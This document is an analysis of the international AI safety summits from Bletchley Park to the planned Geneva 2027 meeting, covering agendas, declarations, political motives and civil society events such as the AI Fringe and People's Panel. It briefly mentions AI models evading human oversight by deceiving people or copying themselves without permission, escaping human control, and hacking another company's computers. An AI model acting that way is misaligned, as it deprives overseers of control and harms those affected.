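The hosts did include social harms, in Roundtable 4. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy expert at Stanford, chaired the discussion. Its summary has almost the same message as Harris's speech, and describes the known societal risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The participants wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy and liability, and to put ordinary citizens, including young people, on advisory boards.

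Existential risk got less attention than the open letter suggested it would. It was one topic within roundtable 3, whose participants thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control. But they discussed stronger measures than Sunak had in mind, including "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development. Participants in roundtable 5, which the British technology secretary chaired, concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate".

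The summaries mention privacy, intellectual property, societal bias and the concentration of power, but not the letter's examples of dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Even roundtable 4 was limited to frontier AI. The participants had a wider discussion than the critics expected, but it was mostly about the harms that one kind of AI might cause. Most of the people who could have described other kinds of AI from experience were not there.

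### Political explanations

The government may have had reasons beyond those it stated. Critics and commentators have suggested four. For each, the public evidence shows that someone had a motive or an opportunity, but not that this decided the agenda.

| Explanation | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Britain wanted to lead | Sunak linked leadership in safe AI to jobs and investment | That the wish to lead produced the narrow scope |
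| The US and China could agree more easily on extreme risks | Both signed the declaration | That the hosts chose the scope with this in mind |
| AI companies influenced the agenda | They had a third of the entries on the guest list, and Sunak cited their warnings | That they steered it away from other harms |
| Funders concerned with existential risk influenced it | Sunak quoted a statement from a group that one of them supported | That their money affected the scope |

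Sunak openly wanted Britain to lead, saying that making it a global leader in safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment". He boasted that its spending on AI safety was the highest in the world, and businesses at pre-summit events encouraged him to consolidate this position. But a host can lead on any subject, so ambition alone doesn't explain why he chose frontier risk. The most likely reason is that leading companies had given Britain privileged access to their models, while the EU was already well ahead in writing law for everyday uses of AI.

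Some evidence suggests that extreme risks were an easier subject for diplomacy. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that every country represented at Bletchley Park had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They had already agreed not to develop such weapons, so a promise to stop AI from helping anyone else do so required little more of them. Facial recognition is much harder because governments use it themselves, and a session on "authoritarian biometric surveillance", in the letter's words, would have been awkward with Chinese officials in the room. Yet China also signed a declaration that mentions human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, so general language on those subjects was possible, although specific commitments might not have been.

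AI companies had access to the summit and a motive to influence how governments regulate them. PoliticsHome reported before the summit that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were likely to attend, with very few people from charities and civil society, and that Sunak would interview Elon Musk on stage afterwards. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, said in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it might be in the interests of leading developers "to mystify non-specialists". Officials who think only a few companies understand a technology are likely to ask those companies how to regulate it.

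However, the agenda did not obviously favour the companies. It put their products under suspicion, and Sunak said that developers should not mark their own homework. The combination of a summit about their models and a promise not to regulate quickly probably suited them better. They had to answer ministers' questions but left with no new legal duties. A summit on discrimination or copyright might have been less comfortable for them, because people can already sue over those harms.

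The influence of funders is the hardest to assess. In his speech Sunak quoted a 2023 statement in which AI experts and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement, and one of the centre's main backers was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on existential risk. This connects a funder to words the prime minister used, but Sunak had also heard similar warnings from AI companies and had an assessment from British intelligence agencies. Showing that the money made a difference would require evidence such as an early draft of the scope paper and a record of who asked for the changes.

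None of these explanations affects whether the five premises are true. A prime minister who wanted investment and headlines could still have picked the right subject. The explanations matter more for the claims that outsiders had to take on trust, such as the government's assurance that other forums were dealing with the remaining harms.

### Whether extreme risk crowds out present harms

Many critics of the Bletchley Park agenda assume that attention is limited, so time spent on biological weapons takes time away from discrimination. AlgorithmWatch accepted that considering new risks was not "in and of itself, a bad thing" but asked "who gets attention, and consequently who gets power". Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another depends on whose attention one means.

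Good experimental evidence suggests that warnings about catastrophic risk don't crowd out the general public's concern about immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

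The experiments can't settle the question for governments. A person who reads an alarming headline can worry about it without giving up another concern, but when a minister plans a two-day summit with a fixed programme, some subjects inevitably crowd out others. One of the four Bletchley roundtables on risks was about effects on society, and giving that subject a second roundtable would have meant removing another or making the meeting bigger.

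The money available for addressing AI harms is less fixed than the time at a summit. The $200 million that Harris announced was for the kinds of harm that the summit had set aside, and it was more than the £100 million that Britain had put into its taskforce. The philanthropies might have given it anyway, but the summit gave Harris an occasion to announce it. Critics also organised around the summit. The letter got press coverage because it came out two days before a meeting that journalists were already writing about, and other groups held the AI Fringe, a programme of events on a wider range of subjects, in the same week. In the short term, a narrow summit may well have increased public discussion of the subjects it left out.

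The critics have better evidence in Britain's new institute. Sunak promised that it would examine the full range of risks, including present social harms such as bias. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on severe harms.

Competition for attention may not have been the cause. The government had changed in 2024, and the renaming came weeks after the return to office of Donald Trump, who was hostile to much of the previous American work on bias in AI. Whatever the reason, the institute's staff could no longer make up for what the summit had left out. That weakens the original argument for a narrow agenda, which depended on others doing the rest of the work.

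## How the summits' emphasis changed from Seoul to Geneva

Only the first summit, at Bletchley Park, had a narrow agenda. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" in a declaration reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The next day, ministers gave each goal its own heading in a separate statement. Under innovation, they backed the use of AI in manufacturing, finance and public services, and easier access to AI resources for start-ups and universities. Under inclusivity, they promised AI education and more joint research with developing countries.

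Safety still got the most space, with six of the thirteen paragraphs under the three headings, and most of those six were about frontier models. The ministers said severe risks could come from models that help with chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the next summit, in France, but that summit's final statement does not mention thresholds.

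### Paris

Signatories at the Paris summit in February 2025 set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better international coordination (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They also announced a platform to support AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. This was the first of these summits at which governments discussed how much energy AI uses.

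Frontier risk came up only indirectly, in a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety". The signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". This was the only specific risk they mentioned in the paragraph, and the British hosts of the Bletchley Park summit had left it off their main agenda.

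Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at the University of Cambridge, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He added that current harms also received little discussion. Dropping extreme risks from the main programme therefore made little room for the harms that critics of the Bletchley Park summit cared about.

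The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, one fewer than CSIS counted. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

### The American and British refusals

US vice president JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, in a clip broadcast with Shivaram (2025), in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he gave for the Trump administration:

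- keeping American AI the "gold standard" worldwide
- avoiding excessive regulation
- removing ideological bias from AI
- making AI's growth good for workers

Vance also said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He argued that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". BBC News' *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that French president Emmanuel Macron defended rules as necessary for AI to advance. But CSIS points out that Macron also wanted the summit to convey optimism about AI rather than concern about its risks. Vance and Macron disagreed much more about regulation than about what the summit should emphasise.

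CSIS reports that the United States objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to a report in *The Times* that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, American officials had demanded that it not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Of the three, the final text leaves out only existential risk. If the report was accurate, this was probably a small concession, because the leaked draft had barely touched on the aims of Bletchley Park.

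The British government gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. It agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans.

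The United Kingdom's criticism of the Paris text on national security was fair, since the text mentions neither weapons nor cyber attacks. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is even vaguer about security and has less on global governance. It may have done so because the United States endorsed that declaration too. This doesn't prove that the United Kingdom was following the United States in Paris, but it makes the stated reason harder to accept as the whole explanation.

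### New Delhi

The seven themes of the 2026 New Delhi declaration are skills, access to AI for social empowerment, trust, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. The full text does not contain the words "safety", "frontier" or "human rights" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The section closest to the earlier agenda, "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security and supports voluntary, industry-led measures.

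*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the summit's working groups had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing AI. The declaration welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose. They are probably the same project, renamed without the word "safety".

The ministry lists 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsing the declaration. The countries include the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Early reports gave slightly lower totals. For example, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU.

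The United States endorsed the declaration without accepting international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who spoke at the summit, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The declaration did not call for such governance. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in its short text, and the endorsers merely "take note of" most of the initiatives. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to non-binding cooperation.

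The table shows how the texts changed. The third column gives Singh and colleagues' count of what they call references to "AI safety". They seem to have included other uses of "safe" and "safety", since the exact phrase occurs only twice in the Paris text, once in the name of the Bletchley Park summit.

| Text | Endorsed by | References to safety | Severe frontier risks | Mentions human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
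| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Only by noting the company commitments | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Not counted | Yes, in detail | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Only by praising the earlier summits | Yes |
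| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | No | No |

Companies did use the word "frontier" in New Delhi, where thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, to help researchers study AI's effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in underrepresented languages and cultures.

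Neither promise is mainly about severe risk. The companies' promises about "frontier AI" in Seoul concerned models that might be too dangerous to release, whereas in New Delhi "frontier" mostly indicated which companies were signing. The stated aim of testing in more languages was to make models more reliable and accessible. It could also help prevent misuse, because a developer that tests its safeguards only in English might not notice that they fail in Amharic or Tamil.

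The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

### Why the agenda changed

Each summit had a new host, who could choose a subject that suited its own interests. The timing suggests that the host's choice mattered a great deal for Paris. The leaders in Seoul were already calling the French meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, so France had moved away from the "safety" label at least eight months before Donald Trump returned to office.

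The choice of host can't fully explain the change, because Britain's own emphasis changed too. Britain had founded the series to discuss severe risks, but before the New Delhi summit the UK government published *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), which included plans to support AI in 40 African languages and a computing hub at the University of Cape Town.

The new American administration probably influenced the wording of the later texts more than the original change of theme. The French hosts had already changed the subject before Vice President Vance spoke, so the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which welcomed his speech, gives him too much credit in saying that it reset the international debate. The speech did show other governments what the United States would refuse to sign. A year later, India produced a text that left out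 human rights, binding commitments and new international bodies, and the United States endorsed it. India may have drafted it with American objections in mind, though other governments also had reasons to prefer weak language.

Competition for investment is the best-documented motive. A host that wants to attract investors has good reason not to focus the programme on the risks of their products. In Paris, Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe.

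India's electronics minister said after the New Delhi summit that he expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years. But the two largest pledges Nolan reports are spread over longer periods, with $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035. If both companies spent evenly, only about $54 billion would arrive in the first two years. The announcements still served the host's purpose, and some policymakers thought the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

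Developing countries had a different complaint about the original agenda. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. A government without a leading developer may care more about whether local hospitals can afford a useful model than about when a company in California should withhold one. According to the United Nations, its secretary-general told the Paris summit that AI power "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations were "left out in the cold". Singh and colleagues argue that India's summit made the spread of AI and its effects on development legitimate subjects for international cooperation, rather than issues secondary to safety. Their institution, Carnegie India, advised one of the summit's working groups, so they were not fully independent of it.

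These interests explain why governments added access and development to the agenda, but not why they removed severe risk. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda had all signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which discussed weapons and loss of control in detail. They evidently thought that concern about frontier models was compatible with wanting a share of AI's benefits.

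Some participants had also grown tired of talk about extreme risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that speakers in Paris dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards. In *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, Digital Watch partly blames "alarmist narratives" for damaging public confidence, and hopes for a more mature conversation than one about "doom or blind acceleration". It is hard to tell how far such views caused the change, because a government that wanted to promote investment would have found them convenient whether or not it shared them.

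The evidence suggests that host governments changed the summits' focus mainly for economic reasons, and that American opposition then made it hard to reach strong agreement on the new subjects either.

### Where the work on frontier risk went

Government institutes took over much of the technical work. In Seoul, governments launched a network of these institutes to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to the UK government. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a few months after Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the American centre was still convening the network.

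The retreat from frontier risk was smaller than the new names suggest. Singh and colleagues say the institutes now test AI systems for national security risks, such as cyber attacks and biological threats. The institutes therefore kept much of the work on frontier misuse and gave up some of the work on bias that critics of the Bletchley Park agenda had wanted.

The scientific report also continued after the summits stopped focusing on its subject. Yoshua Bengio's team published the first full edition a week before the Paris summit. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the summit's organisers confined discussion of it to "a back room". Bengio presented the next edition in New Delhi.

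Companies continued to write the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. CSIS found that many signatories had written one by the Paris summit, but that none presented its framework there. They used the summit to show new products instead. The OECD launched a scheme in Paris under which companies report on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and it is preparing a second version of the scheme. The strongest obligations came from EU and California laws rather than from any of these forums.

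Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks frontier risk should stay in separate processes. He argued after Paris that bringing it back to the summits alongside economic growth, inclusion and social harms would confuse the issues, create friction between supporters of each and produce "watered down outputs". A narrow process could draw on technical and security experts, and the United States might accept it more easily because it would not require broad regulation.

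This is close to the British government's argument in 2023, except that frontier risk is now the subject that needs another forum. It has a similar weakness, because if a dangerous model affects everyone, most governments will have had little part in deciding how to test it. Ten countries and the EU agreed to build the network of institutes, while 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

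### A broader agenda without more influence

The 2023 open letter called for governments to discuss a wider range of harms and for the people affected to have a say. The Paris and New Delhi summits made more progress on widening the discussion than on giving those people a say.

Civil society organisations had one fairly substantial official channel before the Paris summit, a working group on AI governance. The group met for seven months and included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its task was to map the field and look for points of consensus, and its two co-chairs released the resulting statement. Civil society organisations could therefore present their views, but the process did not commit governments to anything those organisations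 had asked for.

CSIS observed that industry and investors looked for business opportunities at the Paris summit, while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Many civil society organisations that had welcomed the Bletchley Park summit were extremely disappointed with the Paris declaration, and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase unions and rights groups had used about Bletchley Park. Groups concerned with present harms, such as AlgorithmWatch, were also unhappy with Paris.

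Safety advocates and rights advocates wanted different things, but both wanted governments to put limits on companies, and the Paris statement contained almost none. A host that disappoints safety advocates therefore doesn't necessarily satisfy rights advocates.

The New Delhi summit was much easier to attend, but civil society groups still complained that they were excluded from the main discussions. The official texts show little sign of the crowds' influence.

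The companies' promise to test models in more languages was at least one real gain. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the product of years of research and advocacy. The promise is not binding, but it addresses a specific problem that affects many people outside the English-speaking world. It also suggests that persistent work on a well-defined request can matter more than how many topics the official agenda covers.

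### The UN's Global Dialogue

The United Nations opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate forum with a broad mandate, in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society met for two days. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the central question was whether AI could benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without "catastrophic harm". That question covers both the concerns of the Bletchley Park summit and those of its critics.

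The Dialogue is not part of the summit series. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. The signatories in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to the Dialogue and to a new international scientific panel on AI. The UN's members set the Dialogue's broad mandate, whereas a summit's scope depends heavily on the host government. CSIS reported after Paris that some European officials were considering whether to ask for an end to the summits and rely instead on existing international commitments, including those under the Compact.

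At the Dialogue, Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process that puts people at the centre (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, used the gathering of diplomats in Geneva that month to press for rules on frontier AI. Its report recommended testing these models before deployment and reporting incidents within 72 hours (Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules* (2026) describes the launch).

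A forum this broad is open to Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection that combining every issue leads to weak agreements. It also faces the same American opposition to global governance. Its main advantage is that countries can take part without an invitation from a host.

### Geneva

The Swiss government has set two priorities for the 2027 summit, whose theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One is to use AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and the other is to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". BAKOM describes the two as complementary. The second brings back the word "safe", which was missing from the New Delhi declaration. But "safe use" could mean a hospital checking an AI system before using it on patients, while frontier risk also depends on what developers build.

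Early preparations for the Geneva summit cover many subjects. Participants in a consultation wanted practical governance and open infrastructure that outsiders can audit, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). Swiss officials have emphasised fundamental rights and a rules-based international order (ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). An official preparatory event in November was about how far countries such as Switzerland depend on American and Chinese models (C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). The organisers said that American export controls on frontier models had made the problem urgent.

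Pressure to focus on severe risks again has grown since September 2026. That month, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of especially capable AI (Reich, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, 2026). Critics called their three-point plan a sham solution. In October, members of the Swiss parliament from all political groups demanded that the Geneva summit focus on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). Thirty members from both chambers also formed a parliamentary group on AI (Inside IT, *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026).

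In November, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, set out what such a focus might involve. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, wants an international framework for extreme AI risks, comparable to those for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models, and suggests that a Swiss institute that tests cyber security could do this. In a related proposal from Singh and colleagues, a body like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, would audit models for countries and start-ups that can't afford to do so themselves. The Swiss government's delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, ran CERN from 2016 to 2025.

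A testing body seems more achievable than a regulator. Singh and colleagues see little interest among the leading AI countries in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States has rejected global governance outright. Countries could set up a laboratory and publish its findings without American consent, but testing the most advanced closed models would require their owners' cooperation.

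The Swiss government's position is still mixed. In November it opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared some of the motion's aims (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Twelve days later, Andrey wrote that the government was supporting a motion that he and members of every parliamentary group had submitted. This appears to be a different motion, and it asks for a more ambitious summit and funding for it. The government may therefore be willing to give frontier risk a larger place in Geneva without promising to negotiate rules there.

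## The AI Fringe and the People's Panel of 2023

The first large parallel event in the summit series was the AI Fringe, a programme of public talks and panels held from 30 October to 3 November 2023, the week of the Bletchley Park summit. Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, describes it as run "completely independently" of the summit but intended to complement it. The organisers wanted to add subjects and speakers that the summit had left out, not to protest against it.

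Because the government did not run the Fringe, it could not restrict the subjects discussed there, and the event's friendly tone made it easy for powerful people to come. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, spoke on the first morning. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she called such events "absolutely crucial" for making the voices of broader society heard. But the summit's hosts had no duty to act on anything participants said.

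### Who ran the Fringe

The Fringe was only partly a civil society event. Neff (2023) writes in *AI Safety Summit Diary* that Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised it. The AI Fringe's own report, published in early 2024, lists 24 partners. About half were companies or industry bodies, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and techUK. The rest included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, but no trade unions.

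The list doesn't include sums of money, so outsiders can't tell which partners paid for the week and which contributed only speakers or advice. That would be useful to know because Google DeepMind was one of the companies whose models the summit was supposed to scrutinise.

The Fringe's stated goals were to bring together industry, civil society and academia; to give a platform to all communities, including those historically underrepresented in such discussions; and to improve understanding of AI so that organisations could "harness its benefits". Companies that sell AI and charities that worry about it could both support the third goal.

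Company involvement did not shift the Fringe's focus towards frontier risk. In the report, the industry partners complained of a "binary AI hype and doom narrative" and wanted the government to prioritise AI's present effects on people. The civil society partners largely agreed, but the two groups wanted different remedies. The civil society partners thought voluntary codes did not make companies put safety first, and wanted a new law that would let regulators demand information and enforce their decisions. The industry partners wanted rules for particular uses, written in close partnership with industry, and suggested that the government could rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation if people understood AI better.

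### The programme compared with Bletchley Park

Monday's theme was "AI for everyone" and Tuesday's was how to define AI safety in practice. Wednesday covered biology, people, culture and climate, Thursday covered work, safety, law and democracy, and Friday's sessions were about the future. The main venue was the British Library in London, but other cities, including Bristol and Edinburgh, also hosted events.

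Thursday's programme had a wide mix of speakers. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023), speakers on AI and work included people from Lloyds Banking Group, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Institute for the Future of Work. OpenUK's *Striking the balance* (2023) announced a conversation about open-source AI with the code-sharing platform GitHub. The DRCF (2023), a forum for British digital regulators, held a panel with officials responsible for competition, communications, finance and data protection.

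| Subject | Bletchley Park summit | AI Fringe |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AI safety | Mainly misuse and loss of control at the frontier | A broad range of risks, "not just the most extreme" |
| Work | Mass automation left to other bodies | A panel on jobs and skills |
| Bias | Discussed as an effect of frontier AI | A session on law and bias |
| Democracy | Part of one roundtable | A session on information and democracy |
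| Open models | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release | Benefits as well as risks, and who is liable |
| Climate | Not on the agenda | Part of Wednesday's theme |
| Regulation | A roundtable for national policymakers | A panel of British regulators |

The Fringe and the summit overlapped more than their reputations suggest. Democracy, bias and regulation came up at both, and the Fringe did not exclude extreme risks. Donelan told the audience there that Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about such risks, would speak later in the week. The two programmes differed mainly in which systems people could discuss. A speaker at the Fringe could talk about an old program that ranks job applicants, whereas even the summit's roundtable on society was limited to frontier AI.

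The events also had different purposes. The UK government's first two objectives for the summit were a shared understanding of frontier risks and a process for countries to work together on them. Governments had to agree on a text. The Fringe's organisers never expected participants to agree completely, so they could include almost any subject but had no single set of demands to put to ministers.

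### The AI and Society Forum

The AI and Society Forum, held in London on 31 October, was closer to an ordinary civil society event. Rachel Coldicutt's organisation, Promising Trouble, produced it after campaigners had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent. By 7 October, Coldicutt had concluded that they would not succeed. The government's first press release about the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from universities or civil society.

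The AI and Society Forum offered 154 free tickets to campaigners, activists and "experts by experience", meaning people who know about a system because it has affected them. According to the registration page, the organisers released the tickets in three batches and allocated them to groups such as campaigners, academics and businesses. They wanted to make room for people and organisations that were underrepresented at the week's other events. Free entry alone might not have achieved this, because people who already work on AI policy tend to hear about such events first.

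Coldicutt (2023) reports in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* that about 150 people came. The 18 sessions covered subjects such as racial bias, automation in schools, trade union organising, and the use of AI at borders and in the justice system. Several of these subjects also appeared in the open letter that unions and rights groups had published the day before.

One aim of the Forum was to write an "alternative agenda" for the summit. The Forum came too late to affect the official agenda, because the government had already published its programme and the summit opened the next morning. But Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, came to the Forum for what Coldicutt calls a "side conversation", and Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration the following day.

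### How the People's Panel worked

Most people at these events had chosen to attend, and many worked on AI. To hear from the general public, the campaign group Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI. This was a mini-public, a small group chosen by lottery to reflect the wider population, whose members hear evidence and then make recommendations.

The organisers invited 4,123 people, and 490 said they were interested. They selected 12, of whom 11 took part. Lotteries for mini-publics usually have two stages like this. Invitations go out at random, then a second draw among those who reply balances the group by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Without the second draw, the group would contain too many of the kinds of people who tend to volunteer.

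The second draw can't correct for everything. Only about 12% of the people invited were interested, and they may have been more curious about AI than the rest, or more able to spare most of a week. The members all came from England, so nobody represented Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Eleven people are also too few to include every point of view. If one person in ten holds an opinion, there is about a 31% chance (0.9<sup>11</sup>) that 11 people picked at random will include nobody who holds it.

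Members spent more than 15 hours learning and eight deliberating. They attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts and tried generative AI tools, while professional facilitators from Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions. The Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two University of Cambridge programmes supported the project. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that on Thursday the members watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary, held the day before. The recordings let them follow the summit but not question anyone there.

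The Panel tested whether people who knew little about AI on Monday could contribute something useful by Friday. Connected by Data concluded they could. One facilitator said some members left less fearful and more confident that they could challenge uses of AI that worked against them. The organisers and facilitators had an interest in the Panel's success, so it was sensible to have an independent evaluation as well.

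An independent evaluator still had only 11 people to study. Their experience can show whether the week was well run and whether they felt able to speak, but not how the rest of the public would respond. It is also hard to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the speakers the members heard. The members learned about AI mainly at the Fringe, where companies made up a large share of the partners. A panel that had spent the week listening to specialists in biological weapons might have had quite different priorities.

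### The seven recommendations

The members presented their recommendations on Friday 3 November, and Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published them the same day.

| Recommendation | Detail | Connection with frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A global governing body for AI | Citizens, impartial experts and governments, including the global south | Could cover it |
| 2. A British system of governance with citizens at its heart | Roundtables of experts provide evidence to the government and citizens | Could cover it |
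| 3. Awareness-raising across society | Risks such as social media addiction, as well as opportunities | Slight |
| 4. A safe transition to working alongside AI | Possibly a training fund paid for by employers | None |
| 5. A continued national conversation | Keep the Panel going | Slight |
| 6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs | None given | Slight |
| 7. Transparency at all times | A "black box flight recorder" for AI models | Could help after an accident |

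None of the seven mentions weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. The first and seventh come closest, as they would apply to frontier models along with other AI. The Panel was much more concerned with jobs, education and social media. This is consistent with the survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The Panel's focus does not show that its members rejected frontier risk as a subject, because they were responding to a week of talks that covered many other topics.

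The flight recorder is the most specific proposal and probably the most useful for frontier risk. An aircraft's recorder stores data throughout each flight so that investigators can work out what happened if it crashes. An AI company would keep a tamper-proof record of its model's behaviour, which it would not normally have to publish. If the model broke into another company's computers, investigators could see what instructions it had received and what it did at each step. The same kind of record could also show why a system had rejected someone's benefit claim.

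The members left open who could see the record and what would count as things going wrong. Their recommendation refers to sharing it "openly when things go wrong", while the Fringe report describes it as available to investigators and inquiries. A company would have far more reason to resist open sharing, since a public record could reveal trade secrets or show other attackers how to repeat the attack.

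The Panel wanted binding rules with penalties for companies that broke them. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one member asked. This was closer to the position of the Fringe's civil society partners than to Rishi Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate. The Panel's second recommendation would have citizens work on decisions with the government instead of only commenting on them, as they do in most consultations.

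### The official route into the summit

The UK government's six main partners for its own 24 pre-summit events were techUK, the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum, the Alan Turing Institute and two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy. According to the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the academy hosted a private roundtable on AI for the public good on 12 October, one of four official events whose outcomes were meant "to feed directly into the Summit planning". Neither the Fringe nor the People's Panel had a formal route into the summit planning.

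Four of the government's six partners were also partners of the Fringe: the British Academy, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution. Well-connected organisations could therefore use both routes, while the members of the People's Panel had only the public one.

Even the official events gave participants limited influence. The UK government's summary of the 24 events includes views that may have come from only one participant, and it warns that none should be taken as a majority or consensus position. Participants did not have to give evidence for their views. They broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the summit's agenda but also raised others. The summary says they "helped shape the conversation" but doesn't identify any change the government made to the agenda as a result.

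### Being heard and changing a decision

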